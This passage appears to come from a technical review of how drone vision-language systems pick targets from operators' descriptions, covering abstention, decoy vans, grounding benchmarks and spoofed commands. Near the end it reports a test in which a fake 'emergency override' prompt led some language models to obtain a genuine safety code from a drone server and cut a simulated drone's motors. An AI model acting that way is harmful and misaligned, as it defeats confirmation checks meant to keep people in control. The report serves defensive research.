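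In a drone, the first of these failures would put a box around A or D more or less arbitrarily. If the van is invented, a system that must output a box would have to put it around something else. A drone that can't see the van probably should search for it, but it would be a mistake to assume that whatever it finds is the right van.

### When the intended target is hidden

The missing objects in RoboAbstention were deliberately out of place, such as a rubber duck. But when an adversary hides van A, the yard is full of other vans, so the description still looks reasonable.

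Guo and colleagues tested something closer to this by editing objects out of photographs and then asking about them, such as what colour the missing dog was. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 96.3% of the questions correctly when the object was in the picture. After the object was removed, the model reported its absence or otherwise avoided making up an answer only 37.2% of the time. Yet on a larger test set, the model's internal activity indicated whether the object was present with 98.5% accuracy, so the answers often failed to reflect information available inside the model.

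Models are more easily misled about an absent object when the picture contains a lookalike. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about objects that were absent from 258 photographs, and tested five of the models again in a reasoning mode. Average accuracy was 72.8% when a question assumed that an ordinary absent object was there, and 43.5% when the absent object resembled something in the picture, as a magazine resembles a newspaper. The five models tested both ways averaged 60.9% without reasoning and 40.2% with it.

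The wording of the question also affected accuracy. The models were right 77.8% of the time when asked directly whether the lookalike was in the image. The command "Follow the white van with a ladder" presupposes that the van exists, so a system may do better if it first checks whether such a van is in view.

Guo and colleagues tried a version of this. Making Qwen3-VL-30B check for the object before every answer raised its accuracy on questions about missing objects to 83.2%, but lowered it on questions about present ones from 96.3% to 89.3%. Using their detector to decide when to check gave 82.5% for missing objects and 95.5% for present ones. Both experiments used questions about ground-level photographs, so they show how readily models accept a false premise but not how often a drone would select the wrong box.

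### Checking each part of the description

Park and colleagues built a system, VIRO, that can abstain partway through a search. A language model first turns the description into a short program made of fixed operations. For the yard, the program would go roughly as follows:

1. Find the vans. This returns A, B and C.
2. Keep the white ones. All three remain.
3. Keep those with a ladder. A and B remain.
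4. Find the blue truck.
5. Keep the vans near the truck. Only A remains.

If A has driven off, step 3 leaves only B and step 5 leaves nothing, so the program stops and reports that there is no target. If the truck is missing, the program stops at step 4. A system that scores the whole phrase at once could still return B because B has two of the three features.

Each operation also needs protection from mistakes by the detector, which may return a confident box for an object that isn't there. VIRO therefore cuts out each proposed object and gives it to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It compares the proposed label with *K* common categories, one at a time, and averages the results:

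*S* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) ÷ *K*

Each *p* is the probability CLIP assigns to the proposed label over one of the other categories. If "van" gets 0.95 against one category, 0.90 against a second and 0.55 against a third, *S* is 0.80. VIRO discards the box if *S* falls below a threshold. Park and colleagues set a separate threshold for each label, because CLIP tends to give common labels such as "car" higher scores than rare ones.

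VIRO was tested on ordinary photographs, with one set of descriptions that had a target and another that had none. These are the results for descriptions of people.

| Method | Correct when target present | Correct when target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 57.2% | 22.8% |
| ViperGPT | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| HYDRA | 62.8% | 7.5% |
| NAVER | 64.2% | 3.4% |
| VIRO | 71.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, standard prompt | 94.7% | 3.1% |
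| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told it may return nothing | 91.7% | 47.3% |

ViperGPT, HYDRA and NAVER also break descriptions into steps, but they rarely return an empty answer. VIRO rejected about half of the descriptions that had no target. For descriptions of things other than people, which would include vans, it was right 60.8% of the time when the target was present and 52.9% of the time when it was absent.

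The last two rows complicate the case for VIRO. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on absent targets from 3.1% to 47.3% and lowered its score on present ones by three points. With that sentence, the model rejects absent targets nearly as well as VIRO and locates present ones far better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Park and colleagues class Qwen2.5-VL-72B with the models trained for this kind of task, whereas VIRO combines general-purpose parts, but it is still the relevant comparison for an operator choosing a system.

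Step-by-step checking lets the operator, or an engineer afterwards, see which step failed. VIRO also writes its program once and reuses it on every image. Running it takes about 0.7 seconds per image on the graphics card that Park and colleagues used. On video from wearable cameras, where the target goes in and out of view, VIRO was right on 51.9% of frames, compared with 23.0% for ViperGPT, but its accuracy on frames that showed the target was only 36.2%.

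VIRO also loses some correct selections by abstaining. When Park and colleagues made it always return a box, it found 75.0% of the people who were present, about three points more than when it could abstain.

None of this helps much against van D, which passes every step because it is a white van with a ladder near the truck. Both A and D would remain at the end of the program. Counting the matches would reveal the ambiguity, but the tests covered only absent targets, so they don't show whether VIRO would handle two matches well.

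### Training a model to answer "none"

Yang and colleagues instead changed the model itself. Their method, RC-GRPO, was published in August 2026. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several answers to the same question and training strengthens those that score above the group's average.

Ordinary GRPO has trouble teaching a model to answer "none" if the model never gives that answer. When the target is absent, every box the model produces scores zero, so no answer beats the average and training has nothing to reinforce. RC-GRPO forces one of the answers to be "There are none" whenever the model hasn't produced it, so training can reward that answer when it is right.

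The opposite danger is that the model learns to refuse everything, since saying "none" is much easier than drawing an accurate box. Yang and colleagues counter this with a penalty. In the first stage of training, the rewards are:

| | Accurate box | Wrong box | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Target absent | – | 0 | 1 |

They also halve the weight of examples without a target. A second stage rewards the model for explaining what doesn't match, for example that the dog is behind the woman and not in front of her.

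The training set had 2,000 examples, half with a target and half without. Many of the examples without a target came from changing one detail of a correct description or editing the image. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a benchmark of the same kind.

| Training | Correct when target present | Correct when target absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% |
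| Ordinary GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% |

A high abstention rate means little by itself. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to copy the correct answers, rejected almost every description without a target but found fewer than a third of the targets that were there. If RoboAbstention's prompts had a similar effect, its abstention scores wouldn't show it. Fine-tuning also failed to carry over to a different set of photographs, where it rejected only 12.8% of descriptions without a target, compared with 71.5% for RC-GRPO.

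RC-GRPO loses four points on present targets and gains 56 on absent ones. Yang and colleagues rank the methods by overall precision, in which present targets count three times as much as absent ones because the benchmark has three times as many. The ranking depends on this mix, although they argue that a higher figure means a strictly better model and not merely a different trade-off. RC-GRPO leads ordinary GRPO by 67.4% to 62.5% on their benchmark. If half the descriptions had no target, ordinary GRPO would lead by about 68.5% to 65.4%. The two would score the same if about 40% had none.

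An adversary can change how often targets are present by hiding them, and a model tuned for scenes that usually contain a target will then do worse.

Newer models need this training less. Before any extra training, Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model from a later generation, already rejected 58.3% of the benchmark's descriptions that had no target, and it rejected 71.3% afterward. RC-GRPO doesn't teach a model how to respond when two objects fit, because the model learns to answer only with a box or "none". Ambiguity was by far the weaker of the two areas in RoboAbstention, and neither RC-GRPO nor VIRO has been shown to improve how models handle it.

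### Whether duplicates could stall a mission

If a drone abstains whenever two vans fit the description, an adversary can stop it with one extra van. For some adversaries, abstention does make it easier to avoid being followed. Suppose van D has joined A beside the truck and the model can't tell them apart. The driver of A has a 50% chance of not being followed if the system must choose a van, and a 100% chance if it abstains.

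An adversary who wants the drone to follow D, by contrast, has a 50% chance of success with a forced choice and none with abstention. Whether abstention helps therefore depends on whether following the wrong object or being delayed would hurt the operator more. Abstention replaces a hidden error with a visible delay, but the adversary may only need to cause a delay.

Some descriptions are easier to duplicate than others. Adding a second white van with a ladder takes a vehicle, a driver and a free space beside the truck, while adding a second person in a blue shirt takes only a shirt. A busy lorry park may already contain duplicates, in which case the drone will often abstain even without an adversary.

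A drone that abstains from selecting a target can still keep both vans in view, move to an angle that shows them better, or ask the operator to choose. For the fire-lane operator, it should return both. The duplicate matters only if it is present when the system selects or reselects its target, since a tracker already on A can stay on it. But if the vans leave in different directions before anyone has chosen, a single drone can follow only one, which helps the adversary.

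A more patient adversary could cause refusals until the operator loosens the settings. With the invented scores above, reducing the minimum margin from 0.15 to 0.02 would let the system choose between A and D again. These experiments do not show how operators would respond to repeated refusals, since Yeke, Park, Yang and their colleagues all tested models without an adversary trying to cause refusals.

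### What a refusal costs

Whether to abstain depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the best candidate is the intended target, *W* the cost of a wrong selection and *R* the cost of a refusal. If a correct selection costs nothing, selecting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, so the system should select only when

*p* > 1 − *R*/*W*

Suppose a refusal takes one minute of the operator's time and following the wrong van wastes twenty. The system should then select a van only if it is more than 95% sure. If A and D are equally likely, a guess wastes ten minutes on average, so an adversary would have to cause ten refusals to waste as much time.

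A wrong selection may also do more harm than it first appears to, because a refusal is obvious immediately, while the harm from following the wrong van grows until somebody notices. If the intended van leaves in the meantime, the operator may not be able to find it again.

In a search for missing people, *R* can instead be larger than *W*. The threshold then falls below zero, and the system should always put forward its best candidate. This is why CloudTrack's verifier has instructions to answer yes when in doubt. If several people fit the description, the rescuers should check all of them.

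RC-GRPO's rewards reflect a similar judgement, since refusing a target that is present scores worse than drawing a box in the wrong place. Suppose the model is 70% likely to draw an accurate box when the target is there. If *q* is the chance that the target is there, a box earns 0.7*q* on average and "none" earns 1 − 2*q*. A box earns more whenever *q* is above about 37%, so a model that maximised this reward would sometimes return a box when the target was more likely to be absent than present.

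That may be reasonable for a rescue drone, but it is a poor setting for following one van among several. If the rewards were 1 for any correct answer, 0 for refusing a target that is present and −1 for any wrong box, the same model should return a box only when *q* is above about 83%. Yang and colleagues did not test such rewards, but their experience with ordinary GRPO suggests that the model would also refuse more targets that are present.

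## Decoys that match part of a description

A decoy doesn't have to fit the whole description, as van D did. It only has to fit the parts that the model checks.

Suppose the operator again types "the white van with a ladder, next to the blue truck", but the model checks only for a white van with a ladder. With just vans A and C in the yard, it returns A every time, because C has no ladder. The operator can't tell from these answers that the model ignored the truck. Once van B drives in, A and B match equally well, and the model may return either one.

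| What the model checks | A and B in view | A and C in view | All three in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part | A | A | A |
| White van, ladder | A or B | A | A or B |
| White van, next to truck | A | A or C | A or C |
| White van only | A or B | A or C | A, B or C |

Researchers call a partial check like this a shortcut. Shortcuts persist because they often cause no mistakes. If a description is written as a list of conditions, *H*ᵢ is the set of objects in view that meet every condition except condition *i*. A model that ignores only condition *i* makes no mistakes as long as *H*ᵢ is empty. In the yard, B is in the set for the truck condition and C is in the set for the ladder condition.

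*GridVQA-X* (2026), a framework for evaluating methods that explain models' answers, applies similar reasoning to training. If every red square in the training data is left of the blue circle, a model can learn to count red squares and ignore the words "left of the blue circle". To prevent this, the framework adds shapes that look like the target but don't satisfy the spatial relation.

An adversary exploits a shortcut by adding an object that matches only part of the description, where usually there is none. This takes less effort than copying the target completely, since van B can park anywhere in the yard and van C needs no ladder. But the adversary has to guess which condition the model neglects, and a partial decoy does not work against a model that checks them all.

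### What the older benchmarks missed

RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg have long been the standard tests of grounding. They consist of ordinary photographs paired with descriptions of objects in them. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) found that models did significantly better when they compared an object with others in the same image. But models could solve many of the test items using little of the description.

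In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of the RefCOCOg test descriptions and asked five crowdworkers per picture to pick the intended object from boxes drawn on it. At least three of the five picked correctly for 83.7% of the descriptions, although random choice would have succeeded less than half the time. A model could therefore ignore word order and still score well on this test.

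Akula and colleagues then had crowdworkers rewrite the remaining descriptions to point to a different object while keeping most of the words, such as changing "the blue bike behind the red car" to "the red car behind the blue bike". ViLBERT, the best model at the time, scored 85.9% on the easy descriptions and 70.9% on the rewritten ones. MAttNet's score fell from 81.0% to 54.6%, even though it has a separate module for relations between objects. People scored at least 95% on samples of both.

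### How Ref-Adv tests for shortcuts

Akula and colleagues called their rewritten set Ref-Adv, which is also the name of a different benchmark from February 2026. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to write descriptions for the later benchmark, *Ref-Adv*, that a model can't match to the right object by checking only a few words. The benchmark covers 5,000 objects in 2,833 photographs, and each target appears with at least two other objects of the same kind.

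GPT-4o wrote most of the descriptions in two steps. Given a photograph with each candidate numbered, it first picked out the two most similar objects and listed features that separated the pair from the rest and the two from each other. It then described one of the pair, using one feature of each kind. In the yard, A and B would be the pair. "With a ladder" separates them from C, and "next to the blue truck" separates A from B, so the operator's phrase has the form of a Ref-Adv description. When Dong and colleagues asked for a description in a single step, GPT-4o tended to add redundant details.

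Three annotators checked every description. Each tried to find the object from the words alone, then saw the correct box and judged whether the description was accurate and unambiguous and whether a hard distractor was present. Dong and colleagues kept a description only if all three agreed, which left 18.7% of those that GPT-4o wrote. Other annotators wrote about a fifth of the final set.

Dong and colleagues then altered the descriptions to see how much the models depended on them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

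| Description given to the model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Words shuffled | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| One descriptor deleted | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| "The one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |

"The one" doesn't describe the target, so the last row measures how often the model succeeds by guessing. Dong and colleagues attribute the higher scores on the older benchmarks to bias, such as patterns that a model has learned from similar training data. But chance may explain some of the difference. They note that most pictures in the older collections have only one distractor, and a guess between two objects is right half the time.

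Deleting a descriptor is the most direct test for shortcuts, because a model that never used the descriptor will score the same without it. The score fell by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv and by about 5 on the older benchmarks. Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts, but the figures support this only weakly. If each deletion left exactly two objects that fit, a model choosing between them at random would be right half the time, which is close to the 51.9% that Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored. On this reading, the model did only slightly better than chance even with the full description. Alternatively, many of the deleted details may have been unnecessary, since the annotators didn't check each one, in which case Ref-Adv still contains plenty of shortcuts.

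### Scores on the full set and the public subset

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's drop from about 90% to 58.3% is typical. On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1% and GPT-4o scored highest at 63.7%, but a separate program marked and numbered the objects for GPT-4o, so it didn't have to draw a box.

The distractors probably don't account for the whole drop. Ref-Adv also has longer descriptions, more negation ("the one that isn't silver") and some smaller objects. A badly drawn box around the right object counts as an error too. Dong and colleagues say that models often chose the hard distractor, but don't give a rate.

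Nobody placed these distractors to deceive a model, so deliberate decoys might well cause more errors. The photographs came from two general image collections, not from drones.

Dong and colleagues have also released a public subset of 1,142 descriptions, which most later work uses. Scores on the subset aren't interchangeable with scores on the full set. According to Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, 40% of the subset's descriptions contain a negation, compared with 21% in the full set. The table gives some of Dong and colleagues' results for the subset.

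| Model | All | 2–3 distractors | 7 or more distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no reasoning | 54.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no reasoning | 57.3% | 63.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 67.1% | 69.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.3% | 69.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0% | 70.1% | 56.6% |

Qwen3.5-397B had the best overall score of the models listed, but it beat a model about one-fifteenth its size by less than a point. Every model did worse with seven or more distractors. That group contains only 129 descriptions, so a score of 56.6% means 73 correct answers and could easily be off by eight or nine points. On the full set, scores fell by less than four points in the same comparison, so the effect of a crowded scene may be smaller than the subset suggests.

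Newer models may still take shortcuts. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to locate every object along the way to a target, such as a man at a chessboard, the woman beside him and then the scoresheet she is using. On chains like this, GPT-5.6 Sol found the last object 37.8% of the time but got every step right only 24.0% of the time, so in about one case in seven it found the last object despite an error elsewhere in its answer. Some of these errors may have been loosely drawn bounding boxes. But a model that can find A without finding the blue truck may also accept B.

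### Decoys in the air and on the table

Drone images contain many distractors like van B, which look right but are in the wrong place. *AerialVG* (2025), a dataset of 5,000 aerial photographs with 50,000 descriptions, emphasises positional relations because the objects often look too similar to tell apart. Position may not distinguish them either in the repetitive layouts that Wang and colleagues describe, and CloudTrack's verifier can't use position at all if the cut-out omits the truck.

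The evidence on substituted objects comes from robotics experiments. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The task was to pack a fruit lunch, and the experimenters replaced the red apple with a red block in the same spot. The policies often grasped the block, although one of them, π0.5, rejected it in 85% of trials in a simple, uncluttered setting.

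No apple remained on the table, so the correct response was to abstain. The block lay where the apple had been, so a policy that reached for it could have been repeating a memorised movement. The experimenters therefore also tried new layouts, and in cluttered ones the policies tended to grasp whatever was within reach.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested the robot-control model π0.5 on cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta. The cans have the same shape and require the same movement, so the robot can only tell them apart by their printed designs. Even with the requested can in view, π0.5 made mistakes on drinks that were rare in its training data. A decoy may therefore work better if it resembles the objects that appeared most often in the model's training data, even when the instruction names something else.

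Both experiments involved language, but in neither did an adversary design a substitute around an operator's description. The robots also handled objects within reach, whereas a van may occupy a few dozen pixels in a drone's image. A decoy that carries written words works differently because the model may respond to the words as well as to the object's appearance.

### Choosing words that exclude the nearest rival

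An operator who can see B and C can choose words that rule them out. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) tells people writing such descriptions to survey the other objects, then find something that is true only of the target. Software could test a phrase before suggesting it to the operator. *TempoGround* (2026) requires a description to pass two such tests when several objects of the same kind are in view. A model must use the description to pick the target from all of them, and then to pick the target over one particular distractor.

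Such tests are needed because models often write poor descriptions. For *BOP-Refer* (2026), another grounding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 checked 21,190 machine-written descriptions and rejected 7,984. Of the rejections, 27.7% were for ambiguity and 25.2% were for a landmark that was ambiguous, too far away or missing. An adversary can exploit the use of landmarks by parking a second blue truck beside van B, so that B fits the whole description without having moved.

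Short descriptions can also work well. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a model to write descriptions that are easy to follow, using estimates of where people look as they take in each word. The average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0, while the share of descriptions from which people found the right object rose from 75.2% to 80.0%.

Short descriptions are riskier when an adversary is present. "The van with the ladder" identifies A when only A and C are in view, but not once B arrives. The operator's longer phrase still singles out A. Details that are redundant now can protect against a later decoy, as long as they are visible from the air and the model checks them.

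### Checking every part

A system can also score each part of the description separately and require every score to be high. The scores below are invented, and van A's ladder is half hidden.

| | White van | Ladder | Next to truck | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Van B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

A system that averages the scores picks B, because its ladder is clearly visible and that makes up for its being in the wrong place, while a system that uses the lowest score picks A. But using the lowest score makes the system more sensitive to a single bad reading. If something hid A's ladder completely, A's lowest score would drop below B's.

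Splitting a description into attributes is easier than checking those attributes against an image. For *Open-Text Aerial Detection* (2026), a language model extracted the attributes from descriptions of aerial images, and three experts who inspected 1,000 samples from each dataset found no errors. VIRO, the step-by-step system built by Park and colleagues, checks attributes against the image and rescales part of each candidate's score so that the candidates' shares add up to one. Three vans that match equally well get a third each, and ten get a tenth each. Adding decoys therefore lowers the intended target's score, so VIRO has to adjust its threshold to the number of candidates.

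Checking extra candidates also takes time. *UniGround* (2026), which locates objects in three-dimensional scenes, took 31 seconds to check three candidates and 60 seconds to check ten.

Going through the candidates one by one doesn't guarantee a good result. Rex-Thinker, a model trained to do this, scored 83.5% on a benchmark of descriptions of people but only 42.8% on Ref-Adv, according to Gao and colleagues. Their own model, ReferFlow, reached 67.7%. It breaks a complex description into steps and locates the object mentioned in each. (They appear to have used the public subset, since their score for one other model, Youtu-VL, matches Sato and colleagues' score on it exactly.)

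ReferFlow is small by current standards, with about 2 billion parameters, and the model it started from scored 42.5%. But it also trained on 1.6 million examples, so working in steps may not explain most of the improvement. On another difficult benchmark, an earlier version scored 35.2% when it located the target directly and 37.9% when it always worked in steps. On RefCOCOg, where most descriptions are simpler, working in steps lowered its score by 2.4 points.

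### Reasoning before answering

Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers usually helps on the full Ref-Adv set. GPT-4o rose from 52.3% to 63.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 54.1% to 58.3%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did not improve. On the public subset, the same request lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score slightly, from 54.0% to 52.4%. Models trained to reason show larger gains. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B beat the ordinary version by about 10 points overall, and by almost 19 with seven or more distractors.

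Reasoning had the opposite effect in Yeke and colleagues' tests of abstention, making GPT-5.4 Mini less likely to detect that an object was missing. So reasoning may help a model select A over B when both are in the yard, but make it more likely to select B when A is gone. Ref-Adv can't test for this because the target is always present.

### Agreement among models

Sato and colleagues' system, FORUM, combines the answers of three existing models from different developers. It sends each model the image and description, then groups the returned boxes that overlap. It keeps the group with boxes from the most models and returns the box in that group that overlaps the others most. On the public subset, FORUM scored 69.8%, compared with 65.1% for the best of its three models. It also scored 1.8 points higher than Qwen3.5-397B, a difference of about 20 descriptions.

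Disagreement between models is also a useful warning sign. With a second set of three models, a box was right 31% of the time when only one model supported it, 60% when two did and 85% when all three did. One model's confidence was a poorer guide. Sato and colleagues sampled eight answers from one of the models and found 39 cases in which it kept choosing the same object while the other two disagreed with it. It was right in only a third of those cases. A drone could therefore abstain, or ask the operator, whenever the models disagree.

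The method depends on the models making different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. The three members of the main group missed the target 35%, 35% and 49% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it together in about 6% of cases. They all missed it in about 22%, and in those cases no vote could have recovered the right object. In about another 8%, at least one model chose the right box but the vote selected a different one.

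Voting helped least in crowded scenes. With seven or more distractors, FORUM's average score across three levels of box accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 54.3% for its best member. A deliberate decoy could be even harder to outvote, because all the models in both groups have open weights. An adversary could download them, test decoys against them, and keep only one that deceived all three models in a group.

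## Changes to the operator's words

A decoy only works if somebody puts it in the yard. An adversary who changes the operator's phrase can send the drone after the wrong van without going near the place. The text that reaches the grounding model can go wrong in four ways:

- An adversary forges a whole command that the operator never gave.
- The operator gives a genuine command, and an adversary alters it on the way.
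- Software mishears or rephrases a genuine command.
- The operator's phrase arrives intact, but somebody has added misleading text to the model's input.

A misheard command counts as spoofing only if an adversary caused the error.

### What one word does in the yard

Vans A, B and C are all in view, and the operator means A.

| Phrase that reaches the model | Vans that fit |
|---|---|
| The white van with a ladder, next to the blue truck | A |
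| The white van next to the blue truck | A and C |
| The white van with a ladder | A and B |
| The white van without a ladder, next to the blue truck | C |
| The white van with a ladder, away from the blue truck | B |

Losing a qualifier is less harmful than having one reversed. If *D* is the set of conditions in a description and *M*(*D*) is the set of objects that meet them all, then removing conditions to leave a smaller set *D*′ can only add matches:

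*M*(*D*) ⊆ *M*(*D*′)

Van A therefore still fits after any deletion. A system forced to choose between A and C may still pick A, and one that detects ambiguity can stop and ask. But once "with" has become "without", C is the only van that fits, so checks for ambiguity or a poor match detect no problem. Deleting "not" or "no" can have the same effect.

### Forged and altered commands

False radio orders are much older than drones. In October 1943 the Royal Air Force began Operation Corona, in which German speakers in England imitated the ground controllers of German night fighters and gave the crews false instructions on the Germans' own frequencies. When the Germans switched to a female controller, the British put a German-speaking woman on the air. The crews had little to judge an order by except the voice, language and frequency, all of which the British could copy.

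The modern remedy is to authenticate commands with a secret key. The operator's ground station computes a short tag *t* from the key *k*, a counter *n* and the message *m*:

*t* = MAC(*k*, *n*, *m*)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The drone holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the command if the tags differ. Without the key, an adversary can't forge a command or change "with" to "without" in a genuine one. The counter prevents them from replaying a recorded command.

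Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) combine authentication with other checks in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. They built a server that sits between a language model and a drone. When the model sends a request for an action, such as flying to a coordinate, the server either rejects it or forwards it over MAVLink, the messaging standard that most open-source drones use.

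Ramos Silva and Burke's threat model includes an outside adversary who looks for an open port and tries to send commands through it. This adversary could be anyone on the public internet, or a curious party on the same networks as the development machines. To defend against this, they put the whole system on a private network, and a scan of five machines from outside found no open TCP port. Before that, one of their drone simulators had been open to commands from the entire internet. They don't claim to defend against an adversary who has taken over a computer inside the private network.

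They also treat the language model as untrusted, since it can misinterpret an instruction or be manipulated into making a dangerous request. For each request, the server checks who is asking and what they are allowed to do, then the drone's state, the altitude and a virtual boundary called a geofence. If the request is dangerous, such as cutting the motors, the server replies with a warning and a single-use code, and the model must repeat the request with the code.

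Ramos Silva and Burke wrote 29 adversarial cases and ran them against a simulated drone. The cases included forged, expired and replayed codes, targets beyond the permitted area, and text designed to look like instructions. The server behaved as they had specified in all 29. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, as they acknowledge, because they also built the server, and six of the cases only confirm that earlier faults remain fixed.

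In a separate, more revealing test with live models, the prompt posed as an emergency override and supplied a made-up authorisation code. The server refused every made-up code, along with an order to climb to 5,000 metres. But some models kept trying until they obtained a genuine code from the server, then used it to cut the simulated drone's motors. The server sends the genuine code in the same reply as the warning, so a model that is following the prompt can copy it. Sending the code to a person by another route would prevent this, but Ramos Silva and Burke leave that for future work.

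Over 80,551 calls, the checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds, while a typical call from a model took 211 milliseconds with one type of autopilot software and 377 with the other.

None of the ten missions in their benchmark involved picking an object out of a camera image, and the server's checks would help little with one that did. An order to follow van B passes every check, because the van is inside the geofence, the drone is at a safe altitude, and the operator has permission to follow vans. Authentication proves who sent the words, but not that the software interpreted them correctly. Ramos Silva and Burke write that the server "cannot guarantee the commander's intent".

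The timing of the tag also matters. If speech software turns "without" into "with" before the ground station computes the tag, the drone receives the wrong phrase with a valid tag.

### Commands misheard or rephrased by software

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) ÷ words spoken

The operator's phrase, "the white van with a ladder next to the blue truck", has 11 words, so one substitution gives an error rate of 9% whichever word it affects. Mishearing the first "the" as "a" does no harm, but mishearing "ladder" as "letter" loses the feature that separates A from C. A low average error rate is therefore only partly reassuring, and the rate may be higher for an operator outdoors near running rotors than the developer measured in a quiet room. CloudTrack, RefDrone and Ref-Adv all start from written text,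 so their scores don't include transcription errors.

Synthetic speech can imitate a particular person from a recording, so a familiar voice is poor proof of identity. Transcription makes this worse because the parser receives the same words whoever spoke them. A key stored in the operator's handset helps, because an adversary with a cloned voice still lacks the key. It doesn't help if the adversary can get words into the operator's microphone, for instance by speaking nearby or playing a recording.

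Rephrasing causes errors even when every word has arrived correctly. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their own code had five times turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. Drone software measures height in several ways, including from sea level, from the launch point and along an axis that points downward. On that last scale, 20 means 20 metres below the reference point, so the meaning changed although the number stayed the same.

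One defence is a fixed grammar for the qualifiers that matter. Instead of sending free text, the ground station could fill in a form:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Object | Van |
| Colour | White |
| Feature | Ladder, present |
| Relation | Next to |
| Landmark | Blue truck |

The operator has to fill in every field or mark it "any", so software can't drop the ladder without leaving a visible gap. Ramos Silva and Burke did something similar for movement by giving each frame of reference its own command, so the model has less to guess. But a wrong entry in a form can still be valid. "Ladder, absent" is as well formed as "ladder, present", and it leads to C. A form also excludes descriptions that its designer didn't foresee, such as "the van that came in through the north gate".

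Another defence is to keep the operator's original words beside the parsed version. Software can then check that the parsed version still includes "ladder" and "blue truck", and later stages can use the full phrase. CloudTrack already does part of this, because its verifier receives the complete description.

For spoken commands, the system must also keep the audio, because the error may have begun in the transcript. A person or a program must still compare the versions. A language model that dropped a qualifier as unimportant may also classify the shorter phrase as equivalent, and a person can compare them only if the system reads its version back.

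### How sensitive grounding models are to wording

Rewording a description can change the box a model produces, even when the meaning stays the same. Chang, Li and colleagues built a tool called PEELING to find such cases (*Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction*, 2024). It changes a description in ways that should leave the target the same, then checks whether the model still finds it.

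PEELING first uses ChatGPT to split a description into an object and its properties. "Blue bag with a D logo" becomes a bag with two properties, a colour and a logo. It then builds shorter descriptions by leaving out properties. For each one, a second model answers three questions about the picture: how many such objects there are, whether there is more than one, and whether the object is a reflection. PEELING keeps a shorter description only if all three answers suggest that it still singles out one real object.

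The tool then translates what is left of the phrase into German and back, replaces a word with a synonym and adds a typing error. In the bag example, this produced "blue hamdbag". The model overlooked "blue" and chose the wrong region.

Chang and colleagues tested OFA-VG, one of the best grounding models of the time, on the three RefCOCO collections. They measured the relative loss of accuracy, (*A*ₒ − *A*ₐ) ÷ *A*ₒ, where *A*ₒ is accuracy on the original descriptions and *A*ₐ is accuracy on the altered ones.

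| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original descriptions | 89.3% | 84.4% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy, altered descriptions | 68.0% | 64.0% | 72.7% |
| Relative loss, both changes | 23.9% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Relative loss, removing properties only | 14.6% | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Relative loss, rewording only | 17.6% | 17.4% | 7.7% |

Rewording did more damage than removing properties on all three collections, but the typing errors make it hard to tell how much of the damage came from changes in vocabulary.

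These losses don't show how often the model changed its answer, because a box that moves from one wrong object to another leaves the accuracy the same. The two accuracies also appear to cover different descriptions, since PEELING needs a property it can remove, and only 46% of the descriptions in a sample had one. Finally, people who checked samples judged about 92% of the altered descriptions to be valid, so some of the tests were faulty. But even if the model failed every invalid one, that would explain only about 8 of the 14 to 21 percentage points lost.

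Training on some of the altered descriptions raised the model's accuracy on a held-out set of the same kind from 64.0% to 86.9% for RefCOCO+ and from 72.9% to 91.8% for RefCOCOg.

OFA-VG is now several generations old. The closest test on newer models is Ref-Adv's deletion of descriptors, but its annotators didn't check whether the shortened descriptions still identified the target. Better evidence on rewording comes from models that find buttons and menus on a screen. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 564 screen elements with four instructions, the original and three paraphrases that people had checked for meaning. It then compared the share of elements that a model found with at least one wording to the share it found with all four. The gap was 17.4 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-4B, so the choice of wording decided whether the model found roughly one element in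 six.

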